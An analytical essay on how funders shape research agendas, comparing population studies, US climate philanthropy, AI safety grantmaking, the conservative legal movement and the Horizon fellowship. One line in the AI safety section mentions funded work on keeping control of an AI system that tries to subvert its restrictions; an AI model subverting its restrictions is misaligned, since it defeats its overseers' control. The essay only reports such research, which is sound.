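Applicants also guess what a funder wants and propose that. *Research capacity building through North–South–South networking*, a study of a network of reproductive health researchers, found that members in poorer countries chose topics likely to appeal to donor agencies rather than topics that met local needs. *The role of NGOs’ service delivery experience in developing relevant research agendas* compares several charities in Malawi. One that depended almost entirely on donor grants delayed or dropped several research ideas for lack of money. Another, which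 relied on donations from the public, was largely free to study what it wanted. The comparison is small, but it holds the country and the type of work roughly constant.

Fear of losing a grant can have the same effect. Johnson and Shevin (2025), in *How Philanthropy Can Use the “AI Moment” to Build More Just Futures*, write that when nobody acknowledges the funder's power over grantees, they "engage performatively" and keep real problems to themselves. Shevin used to manage a technology programme at the Ford Foundation, so she has seen this from the funder's side.

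Researchers don't always feel steered by funders. *How Can the Operating Environment for Nutrition Research Be Improved* asked African nutrition researchers who set their institution's agenda. Half of the 202 answers named researchers or their institutions, 28 percent named donors or partners, and 18 percent named governments. Participants also said that international donors funded research according to their own priorities, often without consulting them. Both can be true if researchers choose freely among the topics that have funding.

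Shared measures of success continue to influence a project after the grant begins. If a funder counts new contraceptive users, its grantees will look for ways to raise the count. A researcher who asks whether land reform would do more for poor families will have little progress on that measure to put in the annual report.

### Population studies

American demography began with two kinds of patron, which funded different questions. In the 1930s the federal government hired demographers to forecast the population for use in planning. The Milbank Memorial Fund, a public health charity, paid for research on why couples have children and how to influence them, partly with eugenic aims. Merchant's contrast between the two gives good reason to think that patrons shape a field's questions, because both lines of work belonged to one small discipline in the same decade.

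After the Second World War, the patrons who wanted to influence birth rates became dominant. The Rockefeller Foundation made its first grant to Princeton's Office of Population Research in 1944 and immediately became its largest patron. The Population Council was founded in 1952 and relied on Rockefeller money, and later on Ford money. According to Merchant, foundations used the Council partly to avoid appearing to promote birth control directly, and for over a decade the Council was the main sponsor of demographic research, contraceptive research and family planning programmes.

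In the 1960s the Ford Foundation paid for population centres at the universities of Pennsylvania, Michigan, Chicago and North Carolina. At times, half the students in a centre came from abroad. The Population Council paid for United Nations training institutes in India, Chile and Egypt. Along with fellowships, these centres taught students to see their countries' troubles as population problems that family planning could solve.

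In the Philippines, this influence reached national policy. Mercedes Concepcion took a doctorate at Chicago on a Council fellowship, and in 1964 Ford made her director of a new population institute there. Four years later President Ferdinand Marcos asked her to lead a committee on "the population problem", so he had defined the problem before the committee met. The committee recommended a national family planning programme, which became law in 1971.

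#### The question that dropped out

In the mid-1940s two Princeton demographers, Frank Notestein and Kingsley Davis, blamed imperialism for poverty in poor countries, most of which were then colonies. They argued that colonial governments and foreign companies had introduced enough public health to cut death rates, but had held back the industrialisation that would lead people to have fewer children. They recommended independence and development aid. Within a few years Notestein had dropped imperialism from his account and was arguing that population growth itself kept poor countries poor.

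Hodgson (1983), in *Demography as social science and policy science*, traces the same change through both men's writings from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. He describes it as a shift from a social scientific orientation to a policy one. Roughly, this means moving from asking why birth rates fall to taking lower birth rates as the goal and asking how to achieve it.

Hodgson and Merchant explain the shift differently. Hodgson argues that the demographers' own theory seemed to predict that population would grow faster than the economy in poor countries, which created the demand for intervention. Merchant thinks Notestein was probably responding to sceptical social scientists at the Rockefeller Foundation. She adds that he and Davis never stopped believing that development would lower birth rates, but saw that American philanthropists did not want to pay for development. The timing fits both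 explanations, and both may be right.

The demographers in Notestein's office let the World Bank choose their research question, but they would not supply a conclusion on request. The Bank's president, Eugene Black, asked Notestein for a pamphlet explaining that rapid population growth prevented economic development. Notestein refused because he had no evidence for it. Black then arranged a grant for Notestein's office to produce the evidence, and the office accepted it.

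The result was the 1958 study by Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover. It starts from the identity that growth in income per person is approximately national income growth minus population growth. If national income grows by 4 percent a year, a fall in population growth from 2.5 to 1.5 percent raises growth in income per person from about 1.5 to about 2.5 percent, provided national income growth stays the same.

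It is hard to predict whether national income would still grow by 4 percent, because additional people also work, trade and invest. Coale and Hoover did not have the data to find out, so they simulated India's economy. They assumed that households with fewer children would save more, and that extra people would add too little to national income to offset the larger number sharing it. With those assumptions, halving the birth rate in the simulation raised income per person by 40 percent after 30 years.

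The study showed that lower birth rates could speed up growth if its assumptions held, but the Population Council and Coale himself presented it as if it had shown that high birth rates would prevent growth. Later researchers found that the effect of birth rates on growth depends on a country's institutions and its place in the world economy, which were among the subjects that had dropped out of Notestein's account.

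#### Counting demand for contraception

The Council also paid for surveys of women's knowledge, attitudes and practices regarding contraception. By 1970 demographers had completed about 400 of them in at least 50 countries. Women were asked whether they approved of family planning and whether they wanted more children. The Council cited their answers as evidence of "unmet need" when it urged governments to expand their programmes.

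Merchant doubts that these surveys measured demand well. Interviewers sometimes steered women toward a relevant answer, and some women answered to please them. Others refused to answer, lied or made fun of the questions, but the standard coding didn't record that. Real demand was probably higher than the Council had feared and lower than the surveys suggested. The surveys asked about contraception, and their sponsors read the answers as demand for it. The same budget could have paid for a survey that asked which of several things women needed most.

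People inside the movement noticed the narrowness. In *The Ideological Premises of Western Research in the Field of Population Policy*, Pradervand (1971), who worked on family planning in West Africa, told a conference in Accra that ideology pervaded the Western literature on the subject. Paul Demeny's *Social science and population policy* (1988), published by the Population Council itself, argued that social research on developing countries had come to serve the short-term needs of existing programmes, and that those countries lost the most from the questions social scientists had neglected.

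The Council deserves some credit for publishing Demeny. *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* describes how some demographers had already criticised popular claims about overpopulation and the environment at their own meetings in 1949, 1968 and 1970. The money seems to have affected what demographers studied more than what they privately believed.

French-speaking countries offer a rough comparison because they mostly stayed out of the Council's programmes and sent few students to the United States. Their demographers trained in France, where scholars favoured higher birth rates and generally rejected American ideas about population and development. They had their own blind spots, and French pronatalism was older than the Council, but the contrast suggests that the facts of population growth did not determine a single research agenda.

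#### The funders' reply

Defenders of the foundations can argue that the foundations saw a real problem early. In a 1967 passage reproduced by the Rockefeller Archive Center, Rockefeller Foundation president J. George Harrar wrote that population growth already affected almost everyone. The world's population doubled from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to 5 billion in 1987. Many governments also wanted help. India put family planning into its first five-year plan and asked the Council for assistance.

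Merchant responds that the data were still sketchy when the funders made up their minds, and that surveys they sponsored supplied some of the missing evidence. The historian Frey adds that the preference for fewer births broke sharply with earlier norms, since people all over the world had wanted their populations to grow. Rapid population growth was real, but the claim that it was the main cause of poverty required an argument, which the funders paid for. Their critics have a strong case on the economics but a weaker one when they imply that the growth itself was invented.

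Foundations helped to decide what government money would buy, which weakens another defence, that this money soon outweighed their own. Federal spending on population control abroad grew quickly after 1965, and the United States also supplied most of the early budget of the United Nations population fund, set up in 1969. But in 1963 a National Academy of Sciences panel, which the Council paid for, had already called on the government to support the Council's own activities. The panel's organiser had chosen its main recommendation in advance, and its members did little more than repeat the 1958 results.

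The defence is stronger for the later decades. When Demeny complained in 1988, governments had been paying for most family planning for years, and they too wanted research that served their programmes. *Thirty years of 'strange bedmates'* follows the debate through the United Nations population conferences to Cairo in 1994. There, 42 years after Rockefeller founded the Council, governments replaced population targets with reproductive health and rights as their stated aim.

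### US climate philanthropy

Population studies got its money from a few closely connected foundations. American climate philanthropy had many more donors, but they agreed to follow a common plan.

Several foundations created the Energy Foundation in 1991 to pool their grants for renewable energy and energy efficiency. In 2006 the Hewlett Foundation and others hired consultants to write a strategy, *Design to Win*. Published in 2007, it called on donors to raise climate funding from $210 million a year to more than $600 million. In 2008 the sponsors set up ClimateWorks, a regranting body, to carry it out. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations are losing the fight against climate change* reported that ClimateWorks had taken in $1.3 billion since 2008 and the Energy Foundation $940 million, though much of the money went abroad.

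*Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet, 2018) reports that the network gave out more than $368 million between 2008 and 2011. Most of it supported a price on carbon, renewable energy, an international agreement and the closure of coal plants. The network's main effort in Washington was for a cap-and-trade bill, under which the government would limit total emissions and let companies trade permits, but the bill failed in 2010. Little money went to nuclear power, capturing carbon from power stations, adapting to a warmer climate or grassroots organising.

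Nisbet then counted 2,502 grants, worth $556.7 million, that 19 large foundations made in the United States over the next five years.

| Main purpose of the grant, 2011 to 2015 | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, media and public mobilisation | 151.5 | 27.2% |
| Renewable energy and efficiency | 140.3 | 25.2% |
| Policy on emissions and adaptation | 91.4 | 16.4% |
| Farming, land use and ecosystems | 72.6 | 13.0% |
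| Limiting fossil fuels | 69.4 | 12.5% |
| Transport | 21.0 | 3.8% |
| Other low-carbon energy, including cleaner natural gas | 10.5 | 1.9% |

The foundations made no grants to promote nuclear energy and gave $175,000 to oppose it. They gave $1.3 million for work on carbon capture. Yet several expert projections of how to decarbonise the economy gave both technologies an important role. The foundations also made no grants on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, or on how to govern it.

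Governments and the nuclear industry pay for a lot of nuclear research, so the zero for nuclear energy doesn't show that nobody worked on the subject. Nisbet also classified each grant by its main purpose, which can leave out part of what a grantee does. For example, the Bipartisan Policy Center received $10.3 million from these foundations, and he names it among the think tanks that argued for investment in other low-carbon technologies.

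*Skewed Priorities?*, from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, points out that the Nathan Cummings Foundation funded Nisbet's own research and had given millions to the Breakthrough Institute, which promotes nuclear power. Nisbet discloses the grant, and his counts come from public records, but a reader might discount his choice to highlight nuclear power.

He writes that 20 organisations received more than half of the money, but by his own figures they received $230.4 million, or 41 percent of the total.

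Funding was also much less concentrated than in AI safety. The 19 foundations' shares give a Herfindahl index of about 900, against about 3,300 for AI safety in 2026. Some of the 19 regranted one another's money, so the true figure is higher, but even treating Hewlett, Packard, the Energy Foundation and ClimateWorks as a single funder raises the index to only about 1,800. Dividing money among many foundations will not by itself widen an agenda if they hire the same consultants and adopt the same plan.

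#### Strategy or politics

Critics faulted *Design to Win* for different reasons. Some, including the political scientist Theda Skocpol, thought the funders had relied on deals with industry and neglected to organise the public, leaving nobody to pressure wavering senators. Others thought the plan relied too heavily on carbon prices and renewables, and that support for nuclear power and carbon capture might have won over some conservatives. A third group objected to central planning itself and wanted foundations to place many smaller bets. Nisbet, in his essay *Sciences, Publics, Politics* for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, blames the funders' insularity for "group think" and says that some of them met legitimate criticism with open hostility.

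These diagnoses do not fit together very well, because a campaign that mobilised the left might have put off the conservatives whom a nuclear programme was meant to attract.

The other explanation is that political opposition would have defeated the bill whatever the strategy. Free-market foundations had given more than $550 million during the 2000s to groups that opposed most regulation. Tea Party activists pressed swing-state senators to drop the bill, and opponents tied it to resentment of taxes and President Obama's health reform. Inside Philanthropy's *With Federal Climate Action Back on the Table, How Will Funders Respond?* (2020) says that post-mortems give various reasons for the defeat, though critics often stress the top-down effort and the neglect of the grassroots.

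One failed bill cannot settle this dispute. The case for agenda influence is that the foundations narrowed what they funded, and that holds whether or not a wider programme would have passed the bill.

It is less clear how far the foundations narrowed the whole movement. Delfin and Tang, in a 2007 analysis that Nisbet cites, found that the same foundations also supported local activists and a variety of causes. Big environmental groups also had other income. Inside Philanthropy's *A Bigger Tent* reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council got 16 percent of its revenue from foundations in 2017 and nearly 75 percent from members and other individuals. A group with that budget can afford to ignore a foundation's plan, so its priorities probably reflected its members' views as well.

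The agenda widened after 2010. Foundations gave $16 million for work on fairness to poor and minority communities and $17 million for local adaptation. Grants supporting carbon taxes and cap-and-trade almost disappeared. Some of the change came from the original coalition, but Nisbet attributes much of it to smaller funders who backed complementary or opposing strategies. New money probably helped too. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020), annual climate giving quadrupled in the 12 years after ClimateWorks began.

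### What AI safety policy grants favour

In an October 2025 appeal to other donors, Coefficient Giving sorted its AI grants into three groups.

- **Visibility** covers information about what AI systems can do. Examples include Cybench, a test of hacking ability, and LAB-Bench, which covers biology. Developers and testers use both before new models come out. Coefficient also paid for Epoch AI's data on AI progress and for CSET's on investment and computer chips.
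- **Safeguards** are technical or legal protections. Coefficient supported Redwood Research's methods for keeping control of an AI system that tries to subvert its restrictions. The think tanks RAND and the Center for New American Security received money to study controls built into chips and ways to stop the theft of AI models.
- **Capacity** means people and institutions, chiefly through scholarships and courses.

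The policy work on this list leans toward national security. It deals with weapons, hacking, chips and theft, and none of the examples concerns jobs, discrimination or public protest. The list is an advertisement to donors, so it shows what Coefficient is proud of rather than everything it funds. But the focus on security fits the boundary in Coefficient's call for proposals.

Some of the measures in the appeal also favour work that resembles past work. MATS, a training programme, reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. This is useful evidence that the programme fills jobs, but not about whether the field is working on the right problems.

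### What critics say is missing

The most common complaint is that the field neglects harms AI already causes. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes AI safety as an insular community with "overlapping funding networks" whose concern with future catastrophe leaves out harms to Black people. It notes that leading AI companies design their safety frameworks internally rather than through public deliberation. It also follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing the community's ideas to eugenics.

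Intellectual ancestry in eugenics is poor evidence about today's AI safety grants. In demography the connection to eugenics was direct. Frederick Osborn was secretary of the American Eugenics Society for much of the century, and the Population Council made regular grants to the society while he was the council's president. The argument about AI mostly concerns overlapping ideas and includes no comparable connection. The complaint about priorities can be made without the claim about ancestry.

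Part of this dispute is about the field's name. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from the simple view that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety, including a study of biased hiring software. It argues that many researchers and organisations use a narrower definition centred on catastrophic risks. That definition is legitimate, but people who hold it can't speak for AI safety in the broad sense.

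The terms of Coefficient's governance call imply that research on labour is another gap. Advocates of a pause in AI development have a different grievance. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, has written that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns because doing so might reduce their influence with AI companies. If she is right, their reluctance resembles the climate funders' preference for insiders. But Elmore has a stake in the matter, and a funder might also decline because it thinks a pause is bad policy or that protests won't achieve one.

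AI safety money crowds these subjects out only if they would have had more without it, and it is doubtful that they would have had more money. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna might not have funded research on hiring software even if they had never heard of catastrophic risk. Other large foundations have neglected such work on their own. Johnson and Shevin criticize philanthropy in general, complaining that donors keep funding "positive use cases for AI" but show little interest in communities that resist it. Their example is a group in Minnesota that stopped a plan to predict which children would come into contact with the police, and then struggled to interest funders in spreading its methods.

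Crowding out is more plausible for attention. Legislators have limited time for AI, and a well-staffed set of organisations that agree on what matters will take up much of it. But a lawmaker who first hears about AI from one group may then want to hear from others. None of these critics measures which effect is larger.

### How the AI safety community builds shared beliefs

Money is only one reason why people in a field ask similar questions. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the community by observing its forums, forecasting platforms and competitions. They treat it as an "epistemic culture", meaning a group with its own ways of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. They trace how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety came together, and identify four ways in which these ideas develop and spread:

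1. online community-building, which includes career advice and web forums
2. forecasts about AI
3. research papers
4. prize competitions

Career advice, forecasts and prizes can each influence a field's agenda without any pressure from a funder. Newcomers use career advice to decide which problems to spend their working lives on. A forecast of when AI will surpass humans makes that date seem like the main question to discuss. The organiser of a prize chooses the question and pays others to answer it.

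*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on this work to warn that the AI safety community may develop a monoculture, because it is close-knit, relies heavily on trust and reputation, and has a lot of influence on policy for its size. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes further, saying the community's culture drives much of today's AI research and policymaking.

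Ahmed and colleagues did not explore parallel communities in depth. Economists and climate scientists also have jargon, reputations and favourite forums, so without a comparison it is hard to know whether AI safety is unusually closed or whether any young field would look similar if studied this closely. An ethnography also can't separate the effect of money from that of conviction, since most people in the community joined because they already shared its concerns.

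*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials and disclose the results of adversarial tests. This would make it easier for outsiders to check the field's findings, but it would not give them more say over which questions the field asks.

Moving AI safety research into universities might not prevent a narrow agenda either. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that when researchers built their own institutions, they gave up some of academia's strengths along with its problems. But Ford and Rockefeller put demography inside good universities, and its agenda still narrowed.

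### The funder's case, and signs of a wider agenda

Coefficient defends its focus by arguing that the risks it works on are serious and still neglected. It estimates that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety and security in 2024. If that is the right comparison, a funder has good reason to specialise in these risks, and people who want more research on AI and jobs would do better to seek funding from a labour foundation.

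It also admits that it was slow to see that improvements in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and says it was glad that AISTOF, a smaller fund, had been paying for some of this work. One would hope for this from several funders with independent judgement, though the research was within the usual agenda.

Coefficient says it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as the next grant Good Ventures would make in AI safety. Part of that gap exists because a second donor makes a policy group more credible, and part because Good Ventures chose not to fund some good projects. The estimate is part of a sales pitch, but if it is roughly right, the main donor's boundaries exclude work that its own advisers rate above what it does fund.

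There is decent evidence that funding for AI policy as a whole has become more varied since 2025. Humanity AI and the OpenAI Foundation have announced money for subjects outside catastrophic risk, and Moskovitz now also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient says that AI progress has increased political appetite for advocacy and led to many promising initiatives.

There is less evidence that Coefficient, the dominant funder, has widened its own agenda. Its call for governance proposals kept the catastrophe test throughout, and its largest AI safety grant went to alignment research. Most of the widening so far has come from other donors, much as it did in climate policy. Humanity AI's $100 million a year is about a tenth of what Coefficient expected to spend on AI in 2026.

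The separation between research communities may matter as much as the amount of funding. Demography had no well-funded rival that studied what it ignored, whereas AI safety has one in the researchers who study bias, surveillance and accountability, usually under the name of AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the two fields as silos that use many of the same terms for different purposes. The critics in AI ethics also have funders. For example, Tech Policy Press, which published Johnson and Shevin, received a Ford grant in 2024. These critics ask many of the questions that AI safety leaves out, but a government that takes advice from only one of the two groups may not hear them.

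A count like Nisbet's would be a better test than any of these signs. Manifund's Trace database could supply the grant data, though someone would have to check its subject labels by hand. A useful count would show the shares going to labour, present harms and public campaigns each year, with Coefficient's grants separate from everyone else's.

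## Training, fellowships and careers

Foundations also influence a field by training the people who work in it. A personnel pipeline is the sequence of courses, fellowships and jobs that brings people into a field and into government. In AI safety policy, someone might take an online course from BlueDot, spend two years as a fellow in a Senate office and then join a think tank. Coefficient Giving has paid for work at each stage.

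The effects of training programs and fellowships outlast any single grant because the funder pays for a year or two of someone's career and later employers pay for the rest. The people a foundation trains can also work where it can't, such as in a judge's chambers or at a meeting where committee staff draft a bill, and they bring the methods, contacts and assumptions they picked up in training. They may later hire or teach others who think the same way. But the funder gives up control, since a judge or civil servant owes it nothing and may come to disagree with it.

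The MacArthur Foundation trained nuclear experts this way. The best evidence on such training, though, comes from American law and includes a detailed study of how it changed officials' decisions.

### The conservative legal movement

Conservatives were copying their liberal opponents. In the 1950s the Ford Foundation began spending large sums on liberal-leaning legal organisations and fellowships at leading law schools. By then, lawyers who had come to Washington for the New Deal were moving to private firms, law faculties and civil rights groups. Steven Teles, whose history Muehlhauser summarises, calls the result the liberal legal network.

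The first conservative response failed. Donors funded public interest law firms that each covered one region, which tied the firms to local businesses. Those businesses tended to drop free-market principles whenever state intervention suited them. The firms mostly reacted to cases that liberals had brought and had little agenda of their own.

Law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, did much better. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s, where the Volker Fund paid to bring in one of its founders, Aaron Director. Much of its later growth came from Henry Manne, a law professor and tireless fundraiser. Besides his course for judges, he taught economics to law professors and law to economists, opened the first law school centre for the subject and ran a fellowship that put economics students through law school. Sixteen of the 33 fellows went on to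 academic posts, though some of Manne's other ventures failed.

In the early 1980s, the John M. Olin Foundation began funding law and economics programmes at elite law schools, using Manne's centre as its model. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools felt they had to keep up, and eight more programmes opened between 1986 and 1989, including those at Stanford, Columbia and Berkeley. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field from 1985 to 1989, a small sum for a presence in so many of the schools that train judges and law professors.

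The ideas were also productive. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled articles that went from idea to acceptance by a major law review in four days, because so few people had applied basic economics to law. Many scholars in the field leaned left or just wanted law to be more empirical. A funder who demanded political agreement would have lost these scholars and much of the field's credibility.

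Conservative law students founded the Federalist Society in the early 1980s because they felt out of place in mostly liberal schools. Teles credits it with recruiting students and lawyers, giving them practice in debate and leadership, making conservative legal ideas more respectable, and creating networks among its members. He thinks the networks may matter most. Without them, anyone starting a new conservative legal group would have had to find lawyers and allies from scratch.

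#### Why patient funding worked

Michael Horowitz's 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation changed how conservative donors spent their money. He told them to compete with liberals in universities, rely less on business, and prepare for a long intellectual struggle. He also warned them against work that was easy to count but achieved little, such as amicus briefs (arguments that outsiders submit to a court in someone else's case). The Federalist Society was among the groups that gained from the change.

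Teles's account suggests that donors' patience helped because careers take decades to develop. Someone who joins a student chapter at 24 may become a judge at 50, so a donor who asked for results after three years would have seen only debates and dinners. Giving grantees freedom also helped, because nobody could have known which of Manne's many ventures would succeed. His backers could support him and see which ones lasted.

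But patience can't fully explain the donors' success, since the same movement had also been patient with its regional law firms. The donors did well partly because they read a harsh critique of their work and eventually acted on it. That critique came from inside the movement, and a dominant funder may find it harder to get such criticism from people who depend on its grants.

### What an economics course did to judges

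Manne's Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran from 1976 to 1998. The course initially lasted three weeks, and later at least two. His centre paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families, though classes could run from nine in the morning until ten at night. The lecturers, who included Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson, covered subjects such as prices, property rights, regulation and basic statistics.

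Pro-business foundations and large companies supplied much of the money. Manne asked eleven corporations for $10,000 each, with a pitch that relied heavily on antitrust law, and all eleven paid. He invited every federal judge and admitted them in the order they applied, partly to avoid the accusation that donors were picking their judges.

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026; full manuscript 2024) tested in *Ideas Have Consequences* whether the course changed how judges ruled. They linked attendance records to about 200,000 published federal appeals court cases from 1970 to 2005, and to about a million criminal sentences that trial judges imposed from 1992 to 2003.

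To measure economic language, they used a computer to score each opinion by how close its vocabulary was in meaning to a short list of terms such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". This picks up economic reasoning even in opinions that use none of the listed terms.

#### How the comparison works

Judges who chose to attend the course may have differed from those who didn't, so comparing the two groups could be misleading. Ash and colleagues therefore compared only judges who attended. They used a method called difference-in-differences to test whether a judge changed more after the course than colleagues on the same court who attended at another time.

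Suppose one judge attends in 1980 and a colleague attends in 1986. Between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, the first judge's rate of votes against regulators rises from 40 to 55 percent, while the colleague's rises from 40 to 42 percent. The method attributes the difference, 13 points, to the course. The study does this for all attenders at once, with the equation

outcome = judge effect + court-and-year effect + γ × (1 after the course, 0 before) + controls + error.

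The judge effect controls for whatever is constant about a judge, such as political background, and the court-and-year effect controls for whatever changes for everyone on a court in a given year. γ is the average change after the course, after accounting for both.

This is a causal effect only if when a judge attended was unrelated to changes already under way in that judge's thinking. There are good reasons to believe the two were mostly unrelated. The course was oversubscribed from 1977 until the late 1980s, so many judges had to wait for a later session. The party of the president who appointed a judge did not predict when the judge attended. Courts also assign most cases at random, so judges who had taken the course didn't get different kinds of cases.

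#### What changed

The table gives the main estimates for appeals judges, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Within six years of the course | All years |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in opinions (standard deviations) | 0.36 (0.13) | 0.03 (0.10) |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies (percentage points) | 15.7 (6.7) | 17.2 (4.8) |
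| Conservative votes in economic cases (percentage points) | 30.4 (13.0) | 5.1 (7.0) |
| Conservative votes in other cases (percentage points) | 5.9 (7.4) | 2.8 (4.8) |

The change in language was largest before 1987, when the ideas were newer to most judges. The use of statistical terms did not rise, so the change came from economic concepts rather than statistics.

Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was 8 points for non-drug offences and about 5 points for drug offences, though the increase for drug offences could be due to chance. Ash and colleagues connect this gap to Friedman and other lecturers who wanted to legalise drugs, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the effects differ. Sentences also became about 20 percent longer, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

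#### How strong the causal claim is

The result on regulators matters most for policy, and it has the most worrying flaw. In three of the four versions of the analysis, judges' votes were already shifting in the three years before they attended the course. This early shift disappears under several reasonable adjustments, such as allowing each judge a separate trend. But Ash and colleagues concede that some judges may have already been turning conservative and chosen the course for that reason.

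In the summary statistics, the average rate of votes against these agencies is 87 percent, which leaves little room for a 16-point rise. Federal agencies usually win most of their appeals, so the measure may be mislabeled.

Some results depend on choices in the analysis. The effects on language and regulatory votes disappear unless each judge has equal weight in each year, regardless of caseload. The language effect also stops being significant when the comparison group includes judges who never attended. The result on prison sentences holds under both changes, though the tests can't rule out an earlier trend there either.

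The design is also poor at measuring lasting effects, because the comparison judges eventually took the course themselves. It measures the effect of the teaching together with that of any social ties judges formed, so some of the change may have come from new friends rather than from price theory. Manne's centre kept sending judges material and inviting them to events, and Republican appointees who attended became more likely to join the Federalist Society.

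The claims have become more modest over time. The draft by Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) said that the training predicted judges' decisions better than their political party did. A later working paper by Ash and colleagues listed laxer antitrust enforcement among the effects, though the antitrust analysis rested on only about 100 cases. The published abstract includes neither claim.

The manuscript estimates that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in judicial conservatism since the mid-1970s. It multiplies the 5-point effect on economic cases over all years by the 40 percent of appeals judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. But the 5-point effect is smaller than its standard error, so the course may have contributed nothing to the rise.

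Despite these doubts, there is decent evidence that a short course changed how some officials used their power, even though nobody chose sympathetic students or told them how to vote. Robert Carter, a trial judge who considered himself a social progressive, thought all the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". He still credited the course with teaching him to weigh the cost of a social good against its benefit.

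Ash and colleagues argue that economics persuaded judges because it was a respectable discipline with its own rules, and that judges would have seen through plain advocacy. But the political balance of Manne's course was partly for show. George Priest, who often taught on the course, said that Manne confined liberal economists to safe subjects: "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous."

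The decisions also show how long the effects of training can last. Between 1976 and 2005, judges who had taken the course voted in more than 84,000 appeals cases and wrote the lead opinion in nearly 29,000. Later appeals cases cited those opinions over 300,000 times. Federal judges serve for life, so many were still on the bench long after the donors' money had run out.

### The Horizon fellowship

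The Horizon Institute for Public Service is the closest equivalent in AI policy. It places people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. By July 2026 it had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

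Training AI specialists for government work fills a gap. Irwin (2026), in an article on congressional hiring of AI specialists, found that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Most staff who handle AI also cover several other subjects, and they get their technical knowledge from committee staff. Founders Pledge's recommendation to donors, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, reports that fewer than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government, where pay is far lower and hiring is slow.

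Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, described the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Fellows first spend about ten weeks in part-time training, mostly online, on how the policy world works and how to write for it. Fellows and potential host offices then interview each other, and both have a say in the match. Horizon pays the fellows' salaries. A fellow in the 2026 cohort earned $113,000 a year plus $15,000 for health care, according to Grantable, a database of grants, so funding one fellow for two years costs over $250,000 before overheads. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay government staff in this way.

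#### Who paid for it

Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Coefficient had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. Horizon's founders started the fellowship while they were consultants to Coefficient, an arrangement that lasted until they had their own legal entity. A Coefficient spokesman said that even during that period his organisation took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows.

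Horizon has had other donors since, but it is hard to tell how independent of Coefficient they are. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, shows $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent. Another 46 percent came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which mostly pass on money for other donors. The filings don't name those donors, so the couple behind Good Ventures may have given more than 39 percent.

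Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon now operates independently of Coefficient, but he did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's funding still came from Coefficient. He also said that Horizon has no policy goals of its own, does not ask applicants whether they believe in long-term risks from AI, and does not steer fellows towards particular offices.

#### Do fellows stay in government?

Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows by the time Founders Pledge reported on it, and some were still in the programme. Founders Pledge reported that every fellow who had finished had stayed in policy or public service.

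That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who apply for a policy fellowship already want a career in policy, and some would have found one without Horizon. Founders Pledge relied on interviews with fellows and people who worked with them, and it conceded that it was too early to judge the effect on careers. A better estimate would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out. If 90 percent of fellows and 70 percent of the near misses were in policy jobs five years later, Horizon would have raised the fellows' rate by about 20 percentage points.

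Some fellows move into permanent posts. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time, which moved that person's salary from donors to taxpayers.

#### Older science fellowships

Outside organizations have long funded congressional staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists there since the mid-2010s. Horizon and Coefficient pointed to these programmes when Politico asked about conflicts of interest.

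Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. This principle is reasonable, but it would also restrict the older programmes. Scientific and engineering societies choose and pay many of the Association's fellows, and those societies have views on many policy issues, including research budgets and energy.

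The more important difference is that dozens of societies each pick a fellow, while Horizon runs a single selection process, with one large early patron, for a small set of technologies. The societies' biases partly cancel out because physicists and psychologists want different things. Foundations and societies have long paid for congressional staff, which answers the complaint that such money is improper but not the complaint that too much of it comes from one source.

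### Policy centres and newsrooms

Fellows need places to work, and Coefficient has funded those too. It gave CSET, the Georgetown think tank, $55 million before the centre opened in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. A grant of that size lets a new centre hire dozens of people at once and promise them several years of work, which a series of project grants cannot do.

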